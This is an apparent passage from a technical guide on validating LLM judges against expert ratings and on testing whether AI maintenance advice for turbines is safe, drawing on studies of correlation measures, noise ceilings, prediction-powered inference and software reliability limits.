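The system-level correlation, between the three pairs of averages, is 1, but the item-level correlation, across the nine individual recommendations, is 0. A company could safely use this score to choose model C. But if it sent technicians every recommendation that scored at least 0.5, it would send model A's answer to alert 1, which the engineers rated 1, and hold back model B's answer to alert 3, which they rated 4. Model A's answer could score this high if the reference for alert 1 mostly repeats the symptom, so that even poor answers resemble it.

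Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, describe two more groupings. An evaluator can calculate the correlation across models for each alert and average the results, which gives 1 here, or calculate it across alerts for each model and average those, which gives −1. A company that already uses model C and wants to know which of the model's recommendations need further review needs the correlation across alerts for model C. Papers use similar names for different groupings, so readers have to check the formula. Gao and colleagues call the grouping within each model "item level", while *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses "sample-level" for the comparison of models on each input.

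Gao and colleagues tried 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient on 32 automatic scores and found that the choice changed which scores looked best. Pearson's correlation across all individual texts distinguished the scores most clearly and ranked them most consistently, but a company choosing between models still needs the system-level correlation.

Correlations are usually higher for systems than for single texts, because errors on single texts partly cancel in an average. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports this pattern across several studies. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of questions that require local knowledge, one model judge's correlation with human ratings was above 0.95 for systems in most conditions but around 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers. However, system-level correlations rest on very few points. With two models, the correlation can only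 be 1 or −1. With four, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the experts' order.

### ABB's robotics tickets

*Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models*, by researchers at the industrial robot maker ABB, reports both kinds of correlation. Its models are from 2023, but few industrial studies have checked a judge against experts so thoroughly.

The researchers began with more than 12,000 old support tickets, each describing a problem that service engineers could not solve and had passed on to the product developers. The researchers kept the 2,585 tickets that included three types of log file. Tickets generally did not state the root cause, so the researchers used GPT-4 to extract one from the problem description, the experts' discussion, the messages with support staff and the final solution, and treated it as the reference.

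The tested models received only the problem description and the logs, which were available from the start. A model judge rated how similar each predicted cause was to the reference on a scale from 1 to 10. The best model averaged 3.27. When GPT-4 extracted the causes a second time from the same full tickets, the second set averaged only 7.5 against the first, so even an excellent model would score well below 10.

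Ten experts then produced 53 sets of answers. They had the full ticket and their usual tools, and wrote their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's. Next, they rated the extracted cause, a colleague's diagnosis if there was one, and the predictions of four models.

The experts accepted the extracted cause as correct in 49% of cases, counting answers of "maybe". They considered it as good as their own diagnosis in 55% of cases. They were only moderately confident in 58% of their own diagnoses. On the ten-point scale, they gave the extracted causes an average of 6.0 and their colleagues' diagnoses 7.9.

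| Correlation between | Single diagnoses | Mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, all cases | 0.20 | – |
| Judge and experts, only where the expert accepted the reference | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Different experts | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The researchers conclude that the judge is a good proxy for experts where the references are reliable, and that it can compare models reliably. They warn that it cannot replace experts, especially on single diagnoses. The figures support the warning about single diagnoses, but there is little evidence that the judge compares models reliably.

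The correlation of 0.57 covers only cases where an expert had accepted the reference, and identifying those cases requires an expert to check the references. The paper does not specify whether each mean score is for a model or a ticket. If it is for a model, the correlation is based on four points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.99.

The researchers also point out that the judge's overall averages rank the four models in the same order as the experts' ratings. But on the tickets the experts rated, the judge gave first place to a model that came third overall. The judge's overall averages for three trained versions of the same small model were 2.94, 3.07 and 3.27, and 53 sets of answers are probably too few to separate models with such close scores. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the judge's ranking.

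The references cause two further problems. The small model had trained on references that GPT-4 had written for other tickets, so it may have learned their typical content and wording as well as how to diagnose robots. This could explain part of its lead over GPT-4 itself, which averaged 2.52 without such training. The second problem is that when a reference is wrong, a judge that measures similarity to it will give good answers low scores. In some cases, the experts rejected the reference but rated a model's prediction highly. The researchers found that these predictions depended on the log files, which GPT-4 had not used when it extracted the causes.

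### How high the correlation could be

A correlation of 0.20 is low, but no score could have reached 1, because the experts' ratings contain errors of their own. Suppose each rating is the true quality of the diagnosis plus an error that is independent of everything else. Let *V* be the variance of the quality and *E* the variance of the error. Two experts' ratings have only the quality in common, so the correlation between them is *V*/(*V* + *E*). A perfect score would equal the quality, and its correlation with one expert's ratings would be

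*V* / √(*V*(*V* + *E*)) = √(*V*/(*V* + *E*)).

The highest possible correlation, or noise ceiling, is the square root of the correlation between two experts. For ABB, that is √0.32, or about 0.57. The judge's correlation was 0.20 across all cases, which is 35% of the ceiling. Where experts accepted the reference, it was 0.34, or about 60% of the ceiling if the ceiling is the same for those cases. The judge agreed with an expert in those cases about as well as another expert would, but a better judge could have agreed much more closely.

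Averaging the judgements of several experts raises the maximum correlation a score can have with them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such experts has a reliability of 0.70, so a perfect score could have a correlation of √0.70, or about 0.84, with that average.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the calculation to data in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each. To test the method, he split the raters in existing datasets into halves and compared the predicted correlation between the halves with the actual one. For one set of speech recordings, both were 0.80. For another, with much noisier ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30.

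The ceiling can help an evaluator decide what to improve. Cumlin examined a program that rates speech quality. Across all recordings, its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.87, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, it was 0.39, against a ceiling of 0.70. The listeners were less consistent on these recordings, but that explains only part of the program's lower correlation. A turbine company could make the same comparison for severe faults. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same kind of limit and notes that a score close to it has little room for real improvement.

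ABB's figures are also uncertain because the sample is small. With 53 independent pairs of ratings, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.45, so the judge's scores might be unrelated to the experts'. Each set of answers covered up to four models, which could give as many as 212 pairs. If these were all independent, the interval would be about 0.07 to 0.33. But one expert's ratings of four predictions for the same ticket are not independent, so the true uncertainty probably lies between these two results. An evaluator would need about 350 independent pairs to estimate a correlation near 0.20 to within 0.10.

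The correlation between experts is also uncertain, because it is estimated only from tickets that more than one expert rated. The ceiling would be 0.32 if the true correlation were 0.10, and 0.71 if it were 0.50. ABB's data therefore cannot show that experts agree with each other more than with the judge.

A high noise ceiling does not prove that the ratings are worth matching. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.55 with the average rating of three experts, but only 0.04 with the average rating of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not guessing, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the panel's noise ceiling was about 0.91. But the experts predicted the crowdworkers'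 ratings no better than the judge did.

The experts' ratings varied with the program that had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied more with the news article. Some of this difference may come from the procedure, because the experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right. For the turbine company, this means that a judge validated against general maintenance technicians might not follow the ratings of vibration specialists, even if each group is consistent. Any report of a correlation should therefore describe the panel.

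### Which cases are in the test

The same score can correlate strongly with true quality on one set of recommendations and weakly on another. Suppose a score equals the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the quality of the recommendations has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.80. If all the models are good and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.55, although the score is as accurate as before.

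Scores become harder to validate as models improve. *References Matter* (2025) reports that correlations between similarity scores and human ratings were generally higher for summaries by older programs than for summaries by language models. It also cites earlier research that found lower correlations for better texts. Conversely, adding ten absurd recommendations, such as bicycle repairs for a turbine alert, will raise the correlation of almost any score without showing whether the score can distinguish two plausible plans.

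Choosing difficult cases has a less obvious effect. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic scores on reports that seven models had written about CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. For each model, the researchers chose the 25 reports on which the eight scores conflicted most, and clinicians rated these 175 reports.

GREEN, a score based on a language model trained to count errors in radiology reports, had the highest Spearman correlation with the clinicians' judgements, at 0.70. Another medical score, F1-RadGraph, reached 0.53. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG, a score designed for CT reports, had a negative correlation.

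Choosing reports on which the scores conflict is an efficient way to find out which score to believe in such cases, because clinicians don't spend time on reports that all eight scores rate alike. But the results do not apply to ordinary reports. Suppose two scores each equal the true quality plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Each score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality across all cases, but only about 0.48 in the 5% of cases where the scores differ most, because these cases tend to have the largest errors.

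The selection may also affect the eight scores unequally. The four text-similarity scores tend to move together, so a score that works differently, such as CRG, will often create the conflict that puts a report in the sample. CRG's negative correlation is a good reason to distrust it in those conflicts, but it may do better on ordinary reports. An evaluator who wants to know how the scores perform on both could add a random sample of reports and give the two results separately. Only two reviewers rated the reports, with a second opinion on ambiguous cases, so the clinicians' reliability is also uncertain.

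### Correcting a judge's average

Correlation ignores constant errors. If a judge rates every recommendation two points higher than the engineers do, the correlation is still 1. An error that is the same for every model doesn't change how they rank, but a judge that gives higher scores to numbered steps will favour whichever model writes them.

Close agreement can make such a bias more misleading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, where a sound test should find a difference only 5% of the time. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, false findings were most frequent when the judge's agreement with people was around 0.80 to 0.90. A judge with little random error gives consistent results, so a small preference for one system's style looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no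 grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings in about 37% of one set of comparisons.

A small sample of expert ratings can remove this bias from the average. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (expert − judge) on the items the expert checked.

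If the expert checks a random sample, the second term estimates how far the judge is off on average, so the bias cancels. For example, in the experiment with ten-step plans for turbines and other machines, the judge passed 95% of all the plans. Of the 24 results that an expert also checked, the judge passed 23 and the expert passed 17, so the average difference (expert minus judge) is −6/24, or −0.25. The corrected success rate is therefore 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

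Suppose the judge and the expert disagreed on six results, with the judge more lenient each time, and the 24 results are independent. The difference is then −1 for six results and 0 for the other 18, which gives a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The standard error is √(0.1875/24), or 0.088, so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.17. The judge's average adds almost nothing to this margin because it covers nearly 800 results.

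Both assumptions may be wrong. If the expert accepted the one plan that the judge rejected, they disagreed on eight results, and the margin grows to 0.21. The 24 results also come from only ten cases, so they are not independent. If they carry only as much information as ten independent results, the margin is about 0.27 even with six disagreements. The correction also treats one expert's verdicts as the truth, and a stricter engineer would have produced a lower figure.

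The judge contributed very little to this estimate. The expert's verdicts alone give 17/24, or 0.71, with a margin of about 0.18. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when the judge has scored many more items than the experts, the share of expert ratings it can save is about the square of its correlation with those ratings. In the turbine experiment, that correlation was at most 0.33, so the judge could save at most about 11% of the expert's ratings.

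Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert ratings a combined sample is worth,

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)),

where experts have rated *n* of the *N* items that the judge has scored. The table applies it to 30 ratings out of 1,000.

| Judge | *r*² | Expert ratings that the sample is worth |
|---|---|---|
| ABB's judge, all cases | 0.04 | 31 |
| ABB's judge, accepted references only | 0.12 | 34 |
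| Perfect judge, single ratings by ABB's experts | 0.32 | 44 |
| Minimum that Arawjo recommends | 0.40 | 49 |
| Better judge | 0.60 | 72 |

Arawjo considers a judge with an *r*² below about 0.2 too poor to be worth using, and recommends a minimum of 0.4. With raters as inconsistent as ABB's, even a perfect judge would fall short of 0.4, because it could account for real differences between recommendations but not for the noise in the experts' ratings. Prediction-powered inference may therefore save much less work in industrial diagnosis than on tasks where people agree.

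The method also depends on how the company chooses its sample. If engineers check only the recommendations that the judge marked low, they will not learn how often the judge passes bad ones, and the correction will be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most earlier methods require evaluators to choose items independently of the results so far, and develops a ranking method that relaxes this requirement. For the turbine company, it is simpler to sample at random within the ordinary and severe alerts, correct each group's result separately, and weight the two results by how often each kind of alert occurs.

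Arawjo recommends at least 15, and preferably 30, expert ratings for each model or condition. The turbine experiment had only 12 for each of its two kinds of plan. He also warns against improving the judge's instructions on the same items that are later used to calculate the correction, because the judge's error on those items will then be unusually small.

Gao and colleagues compare two models by applying the correction to the difference between the models' scores on the same inputs. Their version also adjusts the weight given to the judge's scores, so it can use scores that consistently fall as the experts' ratings rise. No version of the correction makes the judge's grade for a single recommendation more accurate.

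### When more than one rating is right

The noise ceiling and the correction both treat differences between engineers as error. But some disagreements are legitimate, such as whether to check the turbine's oil or its alignment first. Evaluators often treat the average or median of the engineers' ratings as the right answer, so a judge can lose marks for an opinion that several engineers share.

Pooling all the items can also make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, five people agreed with each other at 0.70, and a Claude model from 2024 agreed with their majority at 0.72, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's agreement with them was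 only 0.83. On the 16% with the most disagreement, the model's agreement with the majority was 0.37, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.04. The overall figure hid the model's errors on the clear items, where errors are easiest to prove.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed, using human ratings of software texts, that a model's apparent advantage over human raters on disputed items is misleading. On descriptions of code where all three raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was above 0.4, while the raters' agreement with each other was about zero. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the model's place and used the other two to decide which items were disputed. That rater seemed to beat the others by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had. Any rater whose scores aren't used to select the items gains this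 advantage, because the evaluator selects items on which the other raters disagree.

For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues leave out each rater in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the others. They then compare the judge with this result, separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 all agreed with the pooled ratings significantly less than the left-out person did, on every criterion in the three sets of texts. The turbine company could use this method on its 20 severe cases, which have five reviewers each, but not on the ordinary cases, which have two, because leaving one out leaves too few to form a median.

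Leaving a rater out does not show why engineers disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Suppose ten engineers all think that either the oil or the alignment would be a sensible first check, but when they have to choose one, eight pick the oil out of habit. A judge that picks the alignment will agree with only two of them. If the engineers give response sets instead, all ten will accept the judge's answer.

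An evaluator cannot tell this from the forced choices alone, because the same eight-to-two split would appear if eight engineers thought that checking the alignment first was a mistake. The researchers prove that, even when raters make no errors, an evaluator cannot recover the response sets from forced choices unless each response set has its own option. For the turbine, that means adding the answer "either first step is acceptable".

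The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Standard validation with forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. The 2025 version also includes simulations that can help with planning, in which increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. When the options covered every reasonable combination of answers, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings with ambiguous options.

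The turbine company could therefore have reviewers mark every acceptable first check and every acceptable deadline, and count the judge as correct if it chooses one that most of them accept. The company would need to ask reviewers to mark only options they would approve at their own plant, because almost any judge will pass if they mark everything that is possible.

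## Judging whether the advice is safe

A judge can agree closely with engineers across 1,000 recommendations and still approve the one that would injure somebody. One bad grade in 1,000 barely changes a correlation or an average, so an evaluator has to look for dangerous advice separately.

The danger also depends on the circumstances in which the advice is followed. "Open the bearing housing and inspect the liner" is routine advice for a turbine that has stopped and cooled, but dangerous for one that is running. Sometimes advice is dangerous because it leaves something out, and a reviewer looking for false statements can easily overlook the omission.

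### Unsafe errors and average ratings

A short list of unsafe errors gives reviewers something specific to look for. This one is for the turbine bearing (the quotations are invented):

| Error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent shutdown | "Inspect within two weeks", although the temperature is rising every hour | The bearing fails at full speed |
| Work on energised or pressurised equipment | "Open the bearing housing", with no instruction to stop and isolate the turbine and release the oil pressure | The shaft or hot oil injures a technician |
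| Wrong order of steps | "Switch off the oil pumps, then stop the turbine" | The shaft turns without oil and ruins the bearing |
| False reassurance | "The sensor has probably drifted, so no action is needed" | Nobody checks the bearing before it fails |

In the first and last rows, the harm comes from waiting. A reviewer who checks only whether each recommended step is safe will miss both cases, so the instructions should also require reviewers to consider what could happen if the plant takes only those steps.

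Reviewers should also count needless shutdowns, because a model could avoid both errors but create other risks by recommending an immediate shutdown for every alert. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further human error.

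Average ratings can hide all of this. Suppose engineers rate 100 recommendations from each of two systems:

| Rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |

System A's worst recommendations are vague and waste a technician's time. System B's worst five tell the technician to open the bearing housing while the turbine is running. At a plant that receives 1,000 recommendations a year, system B would produce about 50 such recommendations. The company should choose system A, even if its average were somewhat lower.

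Real ratings may not separate the systems this clearly. An engineer might give a 4 to a thorough ten-step plan that omits only the isolation step. The company needs to count unsafe recommendations directly, because some may have high ratings.

### What a clean review proves

Suppose engineers review 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find none that are unsafe. If the true share of unsafe recommendations is *p*, the chance that all 300 are safe is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

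*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

If reviewers check *n* recommendations and find none unsafe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate is roughly 3/*n*. Finding none in 300 is therefore still compatible with a rate of one in 100, or ten unsafe recommendations a year at a plant that receives 1,000.

This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every unsafe recommendation. If they notice only a share *d*, the true limit is the original one divided by *d*. With *d* = 0.7, it rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

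The company can estimate *d* by planting recommendations it knows are unsafe among those the engineers review. If the engineers catch 14 out of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If *d* is 46%, the limit is 2.2%, and it could be higher still if the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own. A second reviewer lowers the limit if the two miss different errors. If each misses 30% independently, together they miss only 9%, and the limit falls to 1.1%, but it stays at 1.4% if they always miss the same errors.

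Ruling out lower rates quickly becomes expensive. The table assumes ten minutes per recommendation and no unsafe findings.

| Rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Hours | Hours if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 710 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 7,100 |

Five thousand hours is about three years of full-time work for one engineer. Even then, a good system could fail the test. A system that makes one unsafe recommendation in 30,000, a third of the rate the last row allows, would have only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 reviews without one. A test that allows for one unsafe finding would need about 47,000 reviews.

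All these limits also hold only if future cases resemble the ones in the sample. If severe faults make up 2% of alerts, a random sample of 300 contains about six. If reviewers find no dangerous advice in those six, the upper limit is 39%, so the model could still be giving dangerous advice on more than a third of severe faults. The company should review a larger group of severe alerts and calculate a separate limit for them.

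*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the same assumption for conventional software. Tests predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use, and a result from one site does not carry over to another. A repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires a long period without failures. The same applies if the turbine company rewrites its model's instructions to prevent one dangerous answer, because the 300 clean reviews were of the old version and the new one might make a different mistake.

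### Can testing alone be enough?

Software engineers debated this question long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours of operation. A system that just met this target would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

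Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to an aviation standard takes only 1.3 years. A model that advises on turbine alerts also receives inputs slowly. But they point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct. If that takes ten minutes, the 1.3 years becomes about 7,900. Maintenance advice does not need to meet an aviation standard, but the engineers' time still matters much more than the computer's.

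Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what someone with no earlier opinion of a program should believe after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same reasoning applies to recommendations instead of hours. If 300 have been safe, there is an even chance that the next 300 will all be safe, but only a 9% chance that the next 3,000 will be.

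Anyone who wants to claim much more needs strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the developer's record. If all *n* of a developer's earlier systems succeeded, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

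In reply, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also reject the fixed limit on testing that some readers attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. By this reasoning, the turbine company could rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 500 hours of review, which would be enough if it doesn't need a lower rate.

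The same article notes that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubt may then be whether the program that grades the answers can be trusted. A model judge could grade 30,000 turbine recommendations, but if it never detects a missing isolation step, 30,000 passing grades are no evidence that the recommendations include that step.

Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions the target itself, asking whether the software must be so reliable for the whole system to be safe. Bad advice does no harm if somebody stops it first. Suppose 1 in 100 recommendations is unsafe, the responsible engineer approves 1 in 10 of those, and the plant's isolation procedure fails to stop 1 in 10 of those approved. Only 1 in 10,000 recommendations would then cause an unsafe act, and nobody would need to review 30,000 of them to show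 that rate.

But the second check may be much weaker on errors that got past the first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Over a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. If the plant's second check catches none of the errors the engineer missed, the rate of unsafe acts is 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated rate.

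### Other protections and their weaknesses

A hazard analysis starts with a possible injury or breakdown, then identifies what advice could lead to it and what would prevent it. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), offers a way to rank the results by how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and whether it would be detected. A failure with a significant effect rates as a medium risk if people or monitoring equipment can detect it and a high risk if they can't.

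The second group includes advice that is "plausible but wrong", such as increasing turbine cooling, which would lower the temperature and hide the misalignment. Adelard generally ranks advisory systems as low risk compared with systems that act on their own, but warns that an advisory system could still be high risk if it misleads operators about critical decisions.

A hazard analysis covers only the hazards that the analysts think of. CISA's guidance contains a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures. The only risk it names is that the plant might replace equipment too early. A failure that the system did not predict could be far more dangerous, but the assessment addresses this only indirectly, by requiring reliable detection. Hazard analysis is also harder for AI than for ordinary software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*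 (2026) attributes this to the lack of a specification of what the AI should do and to its opaque decision-making. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

The company can also restrict what the model may recommend. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025) includes formal rules on what a system may and may not do in its list of controls. The turbine model might be allowed to suggest readings and external inspections but required to refer any question about opening or restarting the machine to an engineer. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US have narrowed a language model's role in another way. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve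 problems*, a tool based on plant data and physics identifies the fault, and the engineers combine it with a language model and other software to explain the diagnosis clearly to operators.

Restrictions work best against dangerous actions. They do little against false reassurance, because "no action needed" is sometimes the right answer and the model must be allowed to give it. A permitted action can also be dangerous at the wrong time. Taking a reading beside the turbine is normally harmless, but not when the bearing is about to fail.

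Rule checks examine each recommendation after the model has written it. For example, a program could reject any recommendation to open the housing before isolating the turbine. IBM's rule checks compare the model's rating of a machine with fixed criteria. Such checks are fast and consistent, but a rule that searches for "open the housing" will miss "take off the bearing cover". For urgent faults, an ordinary temperature alarm is safer than a check on the model's wording, because it protects against a missed shutdown whatever the model writes, provided that the sensor is accurate.

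A measurement can catch a mistake that everyone has accepted. The technician measures the alignment before moving the bearing and confirms that the pressure is zero before opening the oil system. These checks matter most before steps that are hard to undo. CISA recommends training staff to compare AI output with other sensors and with what they can see, hear or feel. The second measurement should come from a different instrument, since a drifting sensor would give the same wrong reading twice. Measurements take time while the turbine is stopped, and they offer no protection if the advice is to do nothing, unless the plant requires a measurement before closing an alert.

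Finally, a responsible engineer can approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The CISA guidance holds humans ultimately responsible for safety and suggests putting AI recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. That procedure gives a named person the authority to reject bad advice, but that person may still approve it. In Ung's simulated chemical plant, most participants followed an incorrect AI diagnosis. Adelard also warns that companies cannot assume an operator will intervene, because some failures look just like correct output.

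The company can also test its sign-off by planting unsafe recommendations, as long as a safeguard keeps any that engineers approve from reaching a technician. It should repeat the test during normal work, since an engineer who approves 40 recommendations in a shift may be less careful than one who knows they are being tested.

### Positions of regulators and standards bodies

CISA and its partners take the firmest position, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and still allows AI to support operators' decisions.

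A model's recommendation to "keep the turbine running for two weeks" is only advice if an engineer checks the temperature trend and the risk to the bearing before agreeing. If the engineer approves it without reading it, the recommendation in effect becomes the safety decision.

Nuclear regulators are still working out what evidence to require. Adelard, a consultancy, considers current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing these systems. It proposes that the UK nuclear industry agree on a set of principles, turn each into specific claims about a system, and identify the evidence that would support each claim. These recommendations are not ONR policy. ONR (2026) has published the results of a seven-month sandbox in which regulators and companies explored how to show that new technology is safe before it is used more widely. The sandbox covered computer vision and data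 classification, so its lessons apply only indirectly to written maintenance advice.

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. It is working with French and German organisations on language processing for nuclear oversight. The American part of the project uses language processing to classify and analyse event reports, while keeping expert judgement "firmly in the loop".

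One gap in the US guides concerns the use of language models as radiation safety advisers. A review described in Nuclear Engineering International found that companies may have commercial reasons to use them this way. A model could track regulations and recommended actions or write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks. A company that wants to use a model for one of those tasks would still need a certified person, however well the model scored.

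IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) reports that nuclear plants use AI mainly in pilot projects and limited deployments, so there is little operating experience for estimating how often it fails. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* includes among its proposed actions defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident.

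IEC 61508 is the central standard in functional safety, the field concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the most demanding safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The standard also recommends stricter development practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still had not agreed on how reliable those practices are likely to make a system. Adelard lists a newer document, ISO/IEC 5469:2024, that deals specifically with functional safety and AI. If a vendor offers the turbine company proof of compliance with a standard, the company should ask what that proof implies about the number of unsafe recommendations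 per 1,000.
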